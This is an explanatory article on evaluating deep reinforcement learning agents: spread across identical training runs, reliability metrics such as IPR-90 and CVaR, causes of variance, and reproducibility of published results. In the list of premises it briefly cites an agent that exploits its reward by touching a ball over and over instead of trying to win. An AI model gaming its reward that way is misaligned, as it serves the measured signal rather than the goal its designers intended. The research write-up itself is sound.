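# Reproducibility and evaluation of deep reinforcement learning agents for reliability and safety

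## How a deep reinforcement learning agent is trained, tested and reported

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers chooses the actions. Researchers have applied the method to robot control, Go, Atari games and competitive video games, and more recently to training language models.

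Two training runs of the same algorithm on the same task can produce agents of very different quality. A reader who sees a high score therefore does not yet know how good the algorithm's next agent will be, or whether to rely on the agent that earned the score.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out the usual notation. At each time step t the agent observes a state Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a reward Rₜ₊₁. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end or a time limit. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes; in deep reinforcement learning this rule is a neural network. The return is the total reward from one episode, usually with a discount factor γ (above 0 and at most 1) that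 makes later rewards count for less. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

E denotes an average over all random factors, such as the starting state and any randomness in the environment or policy. Because J is an average, two policies can have the same J even if one occasionally fails badly.

Discounting makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing anywhere else. With γ = 0.99, a reward 15 steps ahead is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and a reward 200 steps ahead is worth about 0.13. The short route therefore has the higher return, even though the maze has no explicit penalty for taking longer.

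The Atari experiments in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set off much of the later work. The agent received the screen image as input, chose from between 4 and 18 legal actions, and received the change in the game score as its reward. Strictly, the screen is an observation rather than the state, since the agent had no access to the emulator's memory. It worked from the last four frames. Thousands of time steps can pass between an action and the points it earns.

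### The training loop

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data as it learns, whereas in supervised learning the network trains on a fixed dataset of inputs with correct answers, such as labelled photographs. The agent starts with random weights, acts, records what followed, updates its network from those records, and acts again with the updated network. Mnih and colleagues' agent began with purely random actions, reduced the share of random actions to a tenth over the first million frames, and trained for ten million frames in all.

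The training data therefore change as the agent learns. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a policy that currently prefers to go left, so most of its new data come from the left-hand side until its preference switches to the right. They warn that such feedback loops can trap the network in a poor solution or make its values diverge. To counter this, they stored the most recent million frames and trained the network on random samples from them, so that each update mixed old behaviour with new.

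The targets move too. Their algorithm trains a network to predict the return that each action will lead to, written Q(s, a), and has no list of true returns to check against. It uses this instead:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, and the second term is the discounted value that an earlier version of the same network assigns to the best action in the next state s′. Errors in the network's estimates can therefore make the target wrong, whereas in supervised learning the answers are fixed from the start. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls these algorithms much trickier to implement than supervised ones, whose loss functions are stable and easy to optimise.

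Supervised and reinforcement learning also differ in testing. Researchers normally test a supervised model on data they held back from training. Patterson and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning such splits either take another form or do not exist, and researchers typically test an Atari agent on the same game they trained it on.

### The algorithms and the test suites

Seven algorithms recur in research on how reliable these agents are. They differ mainly in whether the network learns the value of actions, the policy itself, or a model of the environment.

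- DQN (Deep Q-Network), the algorithm of the 2013 Atari experiments, estimates the return for each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate.
- Rainbow combines DQN with six extensions that other researchers had proposed separately; *Rainbow* (2017) introduced it.
- TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) adjusts the policy directly, under a limit on how far one update may move it.
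- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) replaces TRPO's limit with a penalty or a clipping rule.
- DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) trains one network to output a single definite action and another to estimate that action's value.
- SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) also trains a policy and a value estimate, but its policy is random and gains a bonus for staying so.
- TD-MPC learns a model of how the environment responds and plans ahead with it.

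Most experiments use one of three test suites. The Arcade Learning Environment offers more than fifty games for the Atari 2600 console, played with a small set of joystick actions. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, but the name also refers to a group of tasks that run on it, in which the agent applies continuous forces to move simulated bodies such as Hopper or HalfCheetah. The DeepMind Control Suite contains other simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, designed so that returns range from 0 to 1000.

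### From episodes to a published score

A published score summarises many episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps. Researchers train an agent from start to finish, which counts as one run, then let it play a number of evaluation episodes (100 in the paper's own Atari experiments) and average the returns. They then rescale the average so that a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1. If a random player gets 200 points in a game, a human 1,200 and the agent 950, the agent's normalised score is 0.75. Finally, they combine the scores across runs and games, often into a single mean or median.

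Researchers usually do three to ten runs per game because runs take a lot of computing time. Five runs on each of fifty-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

Researchers calculate an agent's score in different ways. Some average the last training episodes, while others report the best evaluation reached at any point. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, average over every episode of training, including the early ones, when the agent still performs poorly. Agarwal and colleagues found that switching from final scores to maximum scores on one Atari benchmark changed the results by more than the actual difference between the algorithms. The choice of score matters to much of the field. Jordan and colleagues found that 91% of the empirical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning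 conference, included performance evaluation.

### Two sources of spread

Suppose a team trains one algorithm three times, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random number generators. Runs that differ only in their seed count as identical runs. The team then stops all learning and lets each agent play four episodes. The returns in this table are invented.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Mean |
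|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from run A | 80 | 82 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| Agent from run B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Agent from run C | 30 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 30 |

The last column shows run-to-run variation, which is the spread of performance across identical runs. Each row shows the spread between episodes of a single agent. A and B have the same mean, but B collapsed in one of its four episodes. C never collapsed but performed badly in every episode. The mean of all twelve episodes is about 63, but no agent performed at that level in any episode. A team that had recorded only the third episode would have ranked B last.

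Patterson and colleagues attribute differences between agents to their random initial weights and to the different experience each agent then gets in training. Once training has stopped, the only remaining sources of variation are randomness in the environment and in the policy's choice of actions.

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measured reliability both during and after training. They trained five algorithms 30 times each on a set of MuJoCo tasks, then froze each final policy and ran it 30 times. SAC and TD3, a refinement of DDPG, had the best median performance, but both ranked relatively poorly for consistency from one run of a trained policy to the next. During training, SAC was steadier than TD3 on every measure they used.

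Chan and colleagues measured the width of the spread, and they measured the worst cases with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. In the table, A and B have equal means, but the CVaR for the worst quarter of episodes is 78 for A and 20 for B.

Uncertainty is how far an estimate may lie from the true value, which is different from either kind of spread. The standard error, a common measure of uncertainty in a mean, is about 17 for the three run means in the table. With 300 runs in the same proportions, it would fall to about 1.4, but one agent in three would still be as bad as C. Tanaka and Mahmood consider reporting uncertainty as if it were variation a misuse that can hide large differences between runs.

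### Claims about algorithms and claims about agents

Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to one laboratory rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to the rat's subspecies. "PPO learns this task" is a claim about the algorithm, so the evidence for it is a sample of training runs, whereas a sample of one saved network's episodes is evidence only about that network. A thousand episodes of agent A would not show how often the algorithm produces an agent like C.

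*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a DQN network trained for one Atari game could not play another well, even though the architecture and training procedure were the same for every game. The claim that DQN plays Atari games is therefore true of the algorithm, but it is easy to mistake for a claim about a single trained network.

When training happens in a simulator and the tests are good enough to pick out the best agent, run-to-run variation may only add expense, because the owner can train ten agents, test them and keep the best. This approach fails when the agent learns on the job, because a bad run does its damage before anyone can discard it. That is one of Tanaka and Mahmood's reasons for treating variation as a safety matter. Keeping the best agent also gives no assurance about the next one if the owner later retrains. In research, selecting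 the best runs can mislead readers. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, found it "not uncommon" for papers to report only the top few of several runs, which makes a result about selected agents look like a result about the algorithm.

### Reproducible, reliable, robust, safe

Usage of "reproducibility" varies a good deal between sciences. Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, reviewed the competing definitions, and deep learning researchers have taken up their terms. Methods reproducibility asks whether a report contains enough detail for someone to carry out the same experiment again. Results reproducibility is, in the definition that *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes, "the production of corroborating results in a new study" that follows the same methods. (Their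 third kind, inferential reproducibility, concerns whether people draw the same conclusions from the results.)

Reliability is how consistently an agent performs well across runs and episodes, including the worst ones. Robustness is how well it maintains that performance when conditions change, whether by chance or because of an opponent. Safety here means avoiding specified harms during training and use, and researchers have to measure it separately from reward.

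An invented warehouse cart, which earns reward for each box it delivers, shows how an agent can have one property and lack the next.

Suppose the developers publish their code, settings and seeds, and anyone who runs the code on the same machine gets the same excellent performance from the cart. With new seeds, however, the algorithm no longer outperforms an older one, so the methods are reproducible but the result is not. Agarwal and colleagues reject fixed seeds as a solution because fixing them leaves open whether the algorithm would do well with other seeds, and may favour some algorithms over others.

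Suppose every laboratory that repeats the experiment finds that the carts deliver 80% of their boxes on average, because four carts in five deliver everything and the fifth never leaves its bay. This is a reproducible result about an unreliable algorithm. If the developers fix the fault so that every training run produces a cart that delivers in every test episode, but the cart skids on wet floors, it is reliable but not robust. A later version might cope with wet floors, dim light and people who deliberately block its path. It is robust, but it is not safe if it hits their ankles as it passes because the reward counts only boxes.

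These properties are listed in this order for convenience, and they are not successive stages. For example, a cart that never moves is safe in the narrow sense that it won't hit anyone, but it has none of the other properties except, perhaps, consistency.

### What a reader must assume

A reader may conclude from a paper's high benchmark score that this kind of agent will do a real job dependably. That conclusion requires at least six premises. The list of premises is a reconstruction, and none of the researchers named above defends it.

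1. Another team could repeat the experiment. This is methods reproducibility, and it often fails across the wider field: according to Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, an attempt to reproduce the 30 most cited AI studies had an average success rate of 50.0%.

2. The result would recur. Fresh runs with new seeds would support the same conclusion, so the score was not a matter of a few lucky runs.

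3. The agent in use acts like the agents in the tests. It may come from a new run, and even two agents with equal scores may have learned different ways to earn them.

4. The tests cover the conditions of use. A score from one game or simulator is evidence about that game or simulator; anything further rests on a judgement that the two settings are alike in the ways that matter.

5. The score counts the harms that matter. A designer can leave something out of the reward, and Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for contact with the ball and may learn to touch it over and over without trying to win. Some benchmarks count unsafe events separately, as a cost with its own limit.

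6. The testers ran enough episodes to reveal rare failures. An agent that fails once in 10,000 independent episodes will get through a test of 100 episodes without a failure about 99 times in 100.

A reader who has only the published paper needs all six premises. A company that holds the saved network and tests that same network for its own purpose needs the last three. It does not need the first two, and it largely does not need the third as long as it never retrains or updates the agent. The premises also fail separately, so work on one does not repair another. For example, more runs strengthen the second premise but not the fifth, and extra test episodes help with the sixth only for failures that can occur under the test conditions.

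## How far identical training runs spread, and why

The second premise in the list above is that runs with new seeds would support the same conclusion. That premise is less safe when there is more run-to-run variation, meaning a wider spread of scores across identical runs.

More training runs reduce the uncertainty in the mean score but not the spread between runs. The standard error of the mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs, so quadrupling the number of runs halves it. Chan and colleagues reject confidence intervals as a measure of spread because the interval around the mean can be narrow even when the agents' scores differ widely.

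### One algorithm that looked like two

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, asked whether a researcher could make a standard algorithm look significantly better or worse just by choosing the seeds. This was a practical concern because some public code already included a routine that searched for the best seed. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with the best settings they had found, changing only the seed. They then split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves, which plot return against training time. The two averages differed, and a two-sample t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which most readers would take as strong evidence that two algorithms differ.

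Henderson and colleagues made the result famous. Their paper gives the same t and p values, and the two papers share three authors, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

The experiment shows that such a split can happen, but not how often. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some are bound to look lopsided. The p-value is also too small to take literally, because a test that ranked the observed gap among the gaps from all 126 divisions could not give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. On Hopper, the same procedure gave p = 0.18, which is no evidence of a difference. Islam and colleagues could not get stable results from DDPG on either task, even after tuning, so in that respect it did worse than TRPO.

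### When the average describes no run

Ten runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution of results. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, 11 from MuJoCo and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Some of the distributions were roughly bell-shaped, some had one long tail, and some had two humps. About 68% of them departed significantly from a bell curve on a standard test. On pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed.

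An invented example in round numbers shows what this does to the usual summaries. Suppose seven runs score 800 and three score 0.

- The mean is 560, and no run comes within 240 points of it.
- The standard deviation is about 367. A band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 193 to 927, so its lower edge does not reach the failures and its upper edge is higher than any run scored.
- The standard error is about 116. A band of that width, from 444 to 676, contains no run at all.
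- The median is 800, which hides the failures completely.
- The interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters, is about 720 and hides most of them.

Small experiments can also miss such failures. If an algorithm fails in 30% of its runs, a batch of five runs will contain no failure about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A paper based on such a batch would report a high score with hardly any spread, even if it included all five runs.

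### Measuring the spread with percentiles

Tanaka and Mahmood propose a measure that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They sort the runs by performance, take the gap between the 5th and the 95th percentile, and divide by the range of returns that the task allows:

min-max IPR-90 = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum return − minimum return) × 100%

IPR-90 is the inter-percentile range that covers the central 90% of runs. In the invented example above, where the task is scored from 0 to 1000, the IPR-90 is 80%. The DeepMind Control Suite also has a fixed scale. MuJoCo tasks do not, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments as the ends of the scale. Adding a better algorithm to the study would therefore change the MuJoCo percentages.

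They then compared four algorithms on the 48 Control Suite tasks, again with 100 runs per task. All figures in this table except training steps and task counts are percentages of the 0 to 1000 scale, averaged over tasks.

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps per run | 10 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Median run, 48 tasks | 28.9 | 26.4 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
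| 5th-percentile run, 48 tasks | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| IPR-90, 21 tasks | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| IPR-90 over the last 100,000 steps, 21 tasks | 33.4 | 25.3 | 10.5 | 17.5 |
| Tasks on which even the 95th-percentile run stayed below 200 | 26 | 24 | 17 | 19 |

TD-MPC has the narrowest spread. TD-MPC2, its successor, has a slightly higher median and a wider spread. PPO has the widest spread, despite having twenty times as much training as the TD-MPC algorithms.

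The IPR-90 rows cover only 21 tasks because the measure can make a failing algorithm look reliable. If every run fails, all the scores are near zero and the spread is small. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore left out the 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200. The ranking stayed the same when they computed each algorithm's spread over all the tasks it could manage itself, with 28.2% for PPO, 18.8% for SAC, 17.7% for TD-MPC2 and 13.4% for TD-MPC. A low IPR-90 means little without the median, and the percentages in the table describe the easier half of the suite.

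The measured spread also depends on how performance is defined. Tanaka and Mahmood average over all of training, so a run that learns late but ends well counts as poor. For PPO and SAC, however, the spread was wider in the last 100,000 steps than over the whole of training, so runs that started slowly and then caught up cannot explain the spread.

Tanaka and Mahmood trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games, for 50 million steps a run. Averaged over the games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile run reached 48.8% of the score range, while DQN's 95th-percentile run reached only 28.4%. Years of work on the algorithm had raised the whole distribution but narrowed its spread only slightly, from 17.4% for DQN to 14.3% for Rainbow.

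IPR-90's inventors acknowledge that they had no theoretical reason for choosing 90%, and that the 5th percentile of a handful of runs is little more than the worst run. The second limit makes the measure least useful where training is most expensive and runs are therefore few, as with large language models.

### Unsteadiness within a run and between episodes

Variation across runs is one of three kinds of unreliability that Chan and colleagues distinguish. For each kind, they measure the width of the distribution with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and its worst cases with CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes.

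| | Width | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within one run | Interquartile range of the changes from one evaluation to the next, inside a moving window | CVaR of sudden drops, and of drops below the best level so far |
| Across runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing each curve | CVaR of final performance |
| Across episodes of a fixed policy | Interquartile range of returns | CVaR of returns |

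The two measures of worst cases over time detect different faults. If an agent's return falls from 900 to 850, 800 and then 750, it never drops by more than 50 points at once, but it ends 150 below its peak. That total decline matters to someone who stops training at an arbitrary moment.

Measures of spread can also miss failures that a measure of risk detects. If 20 of 100 runs score 0 and the rest score 800, the interquartile range is zero because both quartiles fall among the successful runs, while IPR-90 is 800. If only 4 of the 100 runs fail, IPR-90 is also zero, but the CVaR for the worst 5% of runs is 160, far below the 800 that successful runs score.

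Chan and colleagues divide their measures by how much the algorithm typically improves in training, while Tanaka and Mahmood divide theirs by the task's score range. If an algorithm typically improves by 200 points on a task with a 1000-point range, and its runs spread over 100 points, the spread is 50% by the first method and 10% by the second. The first method is useful for judging how dependable the learning is, and the second for judging how large the score differences are on the task.

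On 60 Atari games, with five runs per game, Chan and colleagues found that a version of Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, another extension of DQN, but IQN scored better on many of the reliability measures. They also found that an algorithm's rank on one kind of reliability did not necessarily match its rank on the others. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies several of these measures to agents that defend computer networks, and notes that developers need fewer runs to find a good agent when the spread across runs is narrow.

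### Whether supervised learning is really steadier

Tanaka and Mahmood compared their results with 100 runs of each of three supervised tasks: classifying handwritten digits (MNIST), classifying small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and locating objects in larger photographs (Pascal VOC). No run collapsed, and the largest IPR-90 was 5%. They adopted 5% as a rough standard for an acceptable spread, and TD-MPC's average IPR-90 is more than twice that.

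The comparison somewhat overstates how consistent supervised learning is. Even simple networks classify nearly all MNIST digits correctly, so their scores have little room to differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 94.42% on CIFAR-10, with some seeds above 95%. That small difference in accuracy means the better networks made over 10% fewer errors than average. In reinforcement learning, the spread is just as small on tasks that every run solves completely.

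Ceilings cannot be the whole explanation, though. Object detection is much harder than reading digits, yet Tanaka and Mahmood found that the 100 runs barely differed on any of their measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites earlier work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across 50 seeds.

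Part of the small spread that remains in supervised learning may come from chance errors on particular test images rather than from differences in network quality. *On the Variance* divided the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and scored each network on both. Once the networks had trained to convergence, independent errors on individual images accounted for the variation, so a high-scoring seed had mostly been lucky with those particular images. *On the Extreme Variance* cites a correlation of only 3.1% between networks' performance on one set of test data and on another. By contrast, a reinforcement learning run that fails to swing up a pendulum keeps failing in every test.

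Supervised training can still fail in the same all-or-nothing way. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on small labelled datasets. With identical settings and data, some runs ended no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Researchers had blamed the small datasets, so Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and ran 25 seeds on each. Failures became more frequent. When the team trained for as many steps as on the full data, the failures almost disappeared, which showed that they were caused by too little training rather than too little data.

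In the failed runs, the gradients, which determine the direction each weight moves, had shrunk nearly to zero in the lower layers early in training. Restoring a missing optimiser correction that keeps the first steps small made training much steadier, as did training for longer with smaller steps. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also found that runs stopped failing once better training practices replaced the usual ones.

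The spread also depends on what is measured. *On the Extreme Variance* examined certified robustness, the share of inputs for which one can prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. Across only ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8% and the gap between best and worst was 83%. Supervised learning is steadier than reinforcement learning on its usual tasks when measured by accuracy, but it may not be on other tasks or by other measures.

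### From a rounding error to a different agent

Reinforcement learning has another way to turn small differences into large ones. Two DQN runs with the same seed, starting weights and game may differ only in how the graphics processor rounds some of its sums.

1. After some updates, the two networks differ in the last digits of their weights. Both still choose the same actions.
2. Sooner or later, two actions in some state have almost equal estimated values. The tiny difference tips the balance, and one agent moves left where the other moves right.
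3. From then on the agents see different frames, and each stores its own experience in memory.
4. Each network trains on its own memory, so the weights now differ by much more than rounding.
5. The training targets change too, because each network computes them from its own estimates.
6. The agents choose different actions in more and more states, and the process repeats from the third step.

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) calls this the cascading effect. In its experiments, rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to change an action.

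Near-ties between actions seem to be common. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that when DQN trains on Atari games, a single update to its weights changes its preferred action in about 10% of all states. Most of that change may serve no purpose, although the paper also found that it helps the agent explore. Because the preferred action changes so readily, small differences between runs have many chances to lead to different behaviour.

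#### What happens when two agents share their data

If agents diverge because they choose their own training data, then giving two agents the same data should stop them from diverging. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to this by training pairs of agents on 57 Atari games with Double-DQN, a refinement of DQN. The active agent played the game. The passive agent started with different weights and never played during training, but learned from the same batches of data in the same order.

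The passive agent usually failed, even though its partner learned well from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In another version, Ostrovski and colleagues made an exact copy of a trained agent, froze the original, and kept training the copy on data the original produced. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

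An agent's control over its own data lets small differences grow, but it also corrects mistakes. An agent that overrates an action will try it, receive less reward than predicted and lower its estimate. The passive agent overrates actions that its partner rarely takes, and it cannot correct these estimates by trying the actions itself. The experiment studied learning from another agent's data and did not measure run-to-run variation, but it shows that two networks can end up far apart even when trained on the same data.

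*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) offers a looser comparison from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains only on a fixed dataset. The paper describes the variance across seeds as small, with averages between 0.0025 and 0.0043 on four groups of tasks scored from 0 to 1. These variances correspond to standard deviations of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. If the scores were bell-shaped, the central 90% of runs would span about 16 to 22 points, close to what Tanaka and Mahmood found for SAC and TD-MPC2. The tasks and algorithms differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but these results don't support the idea that fixing the data removes most of the spread.

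#### Moving targets

DQN computes its targets from its own estimates, so an estimate that is too high makes the target too high, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states. Taking the maximum over actions makes this worse because it tends to select the action with the most overestimated value.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much the passive agent's learned targets contributed to its poor performance. They replaced those targets with the successful active agent's, so that both networks trained on the same data towards the same targets. The overestimates disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. The researchers concluded that learned targets amplify the problem but do not cause it.

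#### How early luck can persist

Early luck can also have a lasting effect on a run. An agent acts mostly at random at the start of training. If it finds a reward by chance during that phase, its memory contains examples of success to learn from, which a less lucky agent lacks. The lucky agent then returns to the rewarding part of the task and collects more examples.

The network itself can also be damaged. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents' tendency to overfit their first experiences, which harms all later learning. In one experiment, heavy training on the first interactions could ruin the rest of the run. In another, an affected agent had collected data that were adequate for learning, but it could no longer learn from them. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work has shifted from early overfitting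 as the explanation to faults that researchers can measure directly, such as weights that grow too large and "dead" neurons that have stopped responding.

### Allowing one source of randomness at a time

To find out how much each source of randomness contributes to the spread between runs, Nagarajan and colleagues wrote a version of DQN in which they controlled all of them. They confirmed that five runs on the Atari game Breakout gave identical results, then let one source vary at a time, with five runs of 20 million steps for each. They tested each trained agent on 100 episodes from 100 different starting positions. The agent always chose the action it rated highest, so that any difference in score came from the networks.

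| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as % of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Which stored experiences the network trained on | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4 |
| Random exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9 |
| Randomness in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7 |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6 |

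The most striking result is that rounding differences alone produced a spread of 12.4%. They come from the order in which a chip adds numbers, which would not normally be listed among an algorithm's settings. In every group with some randomness, the runs stayed close together at first and then drifted apart, as expected from the cascading effect.

The order of the rows is much less certain. Five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. The interval for rounding is 7% to 36%, and the one for starting weights begins at 26%, so the two ranges overlap. Nagarajan and colleagues could tell those two groups apart only at a lenient significance level of 0.1, and they found no significant difference between starting weights and exploration. The agents in the row for randomness in the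 game played a harder version of Breakout, which sometimes repeated the previous action, and their low mean score inflates the percentage. The percentages also do not add up to a total, since each source can set off the same cascade.

Fixing every source of randomness makes a run repeatable, at least on the same machine and software (the next section covers what else a repeat requires). *GzDRL* (2026) describes a training system for simulated robots. In its tests on a hovering task, five runs with the same seed produced networks with identical weights. With five different seeds, the standard deviation of the final return was 7.05% of the mean. The algorithm was equally variable in both cases, but the runs with the same seed all repeated one draw from its distribution of results.

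### Whether the variation is inherent

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, looked for a more specific cause of the wide spread than the cascade that can arise in learning by trial and error. They studied DrQ-v2, a descendant of DDPG that controls simulated bodies from camera images. For their main experiments, they picked the five Control Suite tasks with the highest relative variation in earlier results and trained the agent 40 times on each.

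In the two-legged walking task, a few runs accounted for most of the spread. They had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of them still had learned nothing after 1,000. The other runs ended with similar scores. The mean score was 769 and the standard deviation was 350, roughly what would result if one run in five scored zero and the rest about 960.

#### Three suspects cleared

Bjorck and colleagues began by testing whether the starting weights and the first random experiences made some runs succeed and others fail. They trained pairs of runs that shared both but differed in all later randomness. The correlation between the two runs in a pair was close to zero, whereas they should have tended to succeed or fail together if some starts were good and others bad.

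This is compatible with the large spread that Nagarajan and colleagues saw when only the starting weights differed. Any disturbance can start a cascade, so changing the weights changes the result, just as changing the rounding does. It doesn't follow that particular weights or rounding errors reliably lead to better results. A developer who hopes to find a good set of starting weights and reuse it would therefore gain little, at least with DrQ-v2.

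Bjorck and colleagues also tested whether the task was so delicate that an agent either stumbled on a narrow solution early or never found it. When they replaced a growing share of well-trained agents' actions with random ones, returns fell gradually, which suggests the task was not that delicate. They also suspected that the network was slow to make sense of the camera images, but starting it with image-processing layers from a successful run left the spread about as wide.

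#### A saturated output

The cause they did find was in the last step of the policy network. The network computes a number x for each joint, and the force on the joint is tanh(x), which always lies between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the network in proportion to the slope of that function, 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 at x = 0, about 0.42 at x = 1, and about 0.0002 at x = 5. An agent whose x has grown large therefore pushes its joints with almost full force all the time and gets almost no training signal to do anything else. All the runs seemed to start out in this condition, and most got out of it, but the failed runs never did.

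Failed BERT runs had the same symptom, vanishing gradients early in training. Keeping the first steps small helped BERT, but doing so in DrQ-v2, by raising the learning rate gradually, reduced the average standard deviation only from 181 to 169. Clipping large gradients, another standard precaution, did not reduce it at all.

Rescaling worked much better. Bjorck and colleagues divided the output of the network's second-to-last layer by its length, so that it always had length 1 and could no longer drive x to extremes. On the walking task, this cut the standard deviation from 350 to 8. They then combined the rescaling with a penalty on large x and extra training on images at the start. Over 40 runs on each of the five tasks, the average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82. The average return rose from 405 to 594, so the spread did not narrow because every agent became equally bad.

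They then tested the combination on 21 tasks, 16 of which they had not used to design it. The average standard deviation fell by more than half, although scores got worse on two tasks, cheetah-run and quadruped-walk. Four of the five tasks with the most remaining variation had sparse rewards, where the agent earns nothing until it comes close to success. Early luck plausibly matters most on these tasks, since an agent that has never earned a reward has little to learn from. Two further changes aimed at those tasks made the total reduction more than threefold.

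#### The same remedy in other algorithms

Bjorck and colleagues studied one agent on one suite of tasks, and they expected the right remedy to depend on the algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood later tested this on PPO and SAC by adding the same rescaling, a more common method called layer normalisation, or both. For each task they compared the IPR-90 and the median before and after. They included the median to catch cases where the spread had narrowed only because every run had collapsed.

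PPO's runs generally either spread less, with little loss in performance, or performed better overall. On finger-spin, where a simulated finger has to keep an object turning, the gap between good and bad runs narrowed visibly, most of all when both methods were used together. With SAC, the spread stayed about the same or grew. Tanaka and Mahmood kept each algorithm's default settings throughout, so SAC might still benefit if retuned for the new layers.

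A large part of the variation in DrQ-v2 therefore came from a fault that a few lines of code could fix, and the same may be true of PPO. Nobody has shown this for SAC. Even TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four algorithms in Tanaka and Mahmood's comparison, has a spread of about 12%. A developer who adopts a stabilising method from another algorithm has to train a new batch of runs to find out whether it helps.

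## What must be specified for a result to be repeated

The first premise was that another team could repeat the experiment, which requires knowing what the original researchers ran. A description like "PPO on Atari, five seeds" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which implementation of PPO, which settings or which version of Atari they used. These choices can affect the results more than the choice of algorithm.

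*Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to repeat an experiment: duplicating it exactly with the original code and seed, redoing it with existing code, and writing new code for the algorithm and getting similar results. Writing new code is the hardest test of a published description, because anything the description left out will probably be missing from the new code too.

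### Five programs called PPO

Most researchers take PPO from a library of ready-made code, and several popular libraries contain a version of it. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found 23 papers whose experiments treated different versions of an algorithm as interchangeable. One paper used SAC from one library for its single-agent experiments and SAC from another for its multi-agent experiments.

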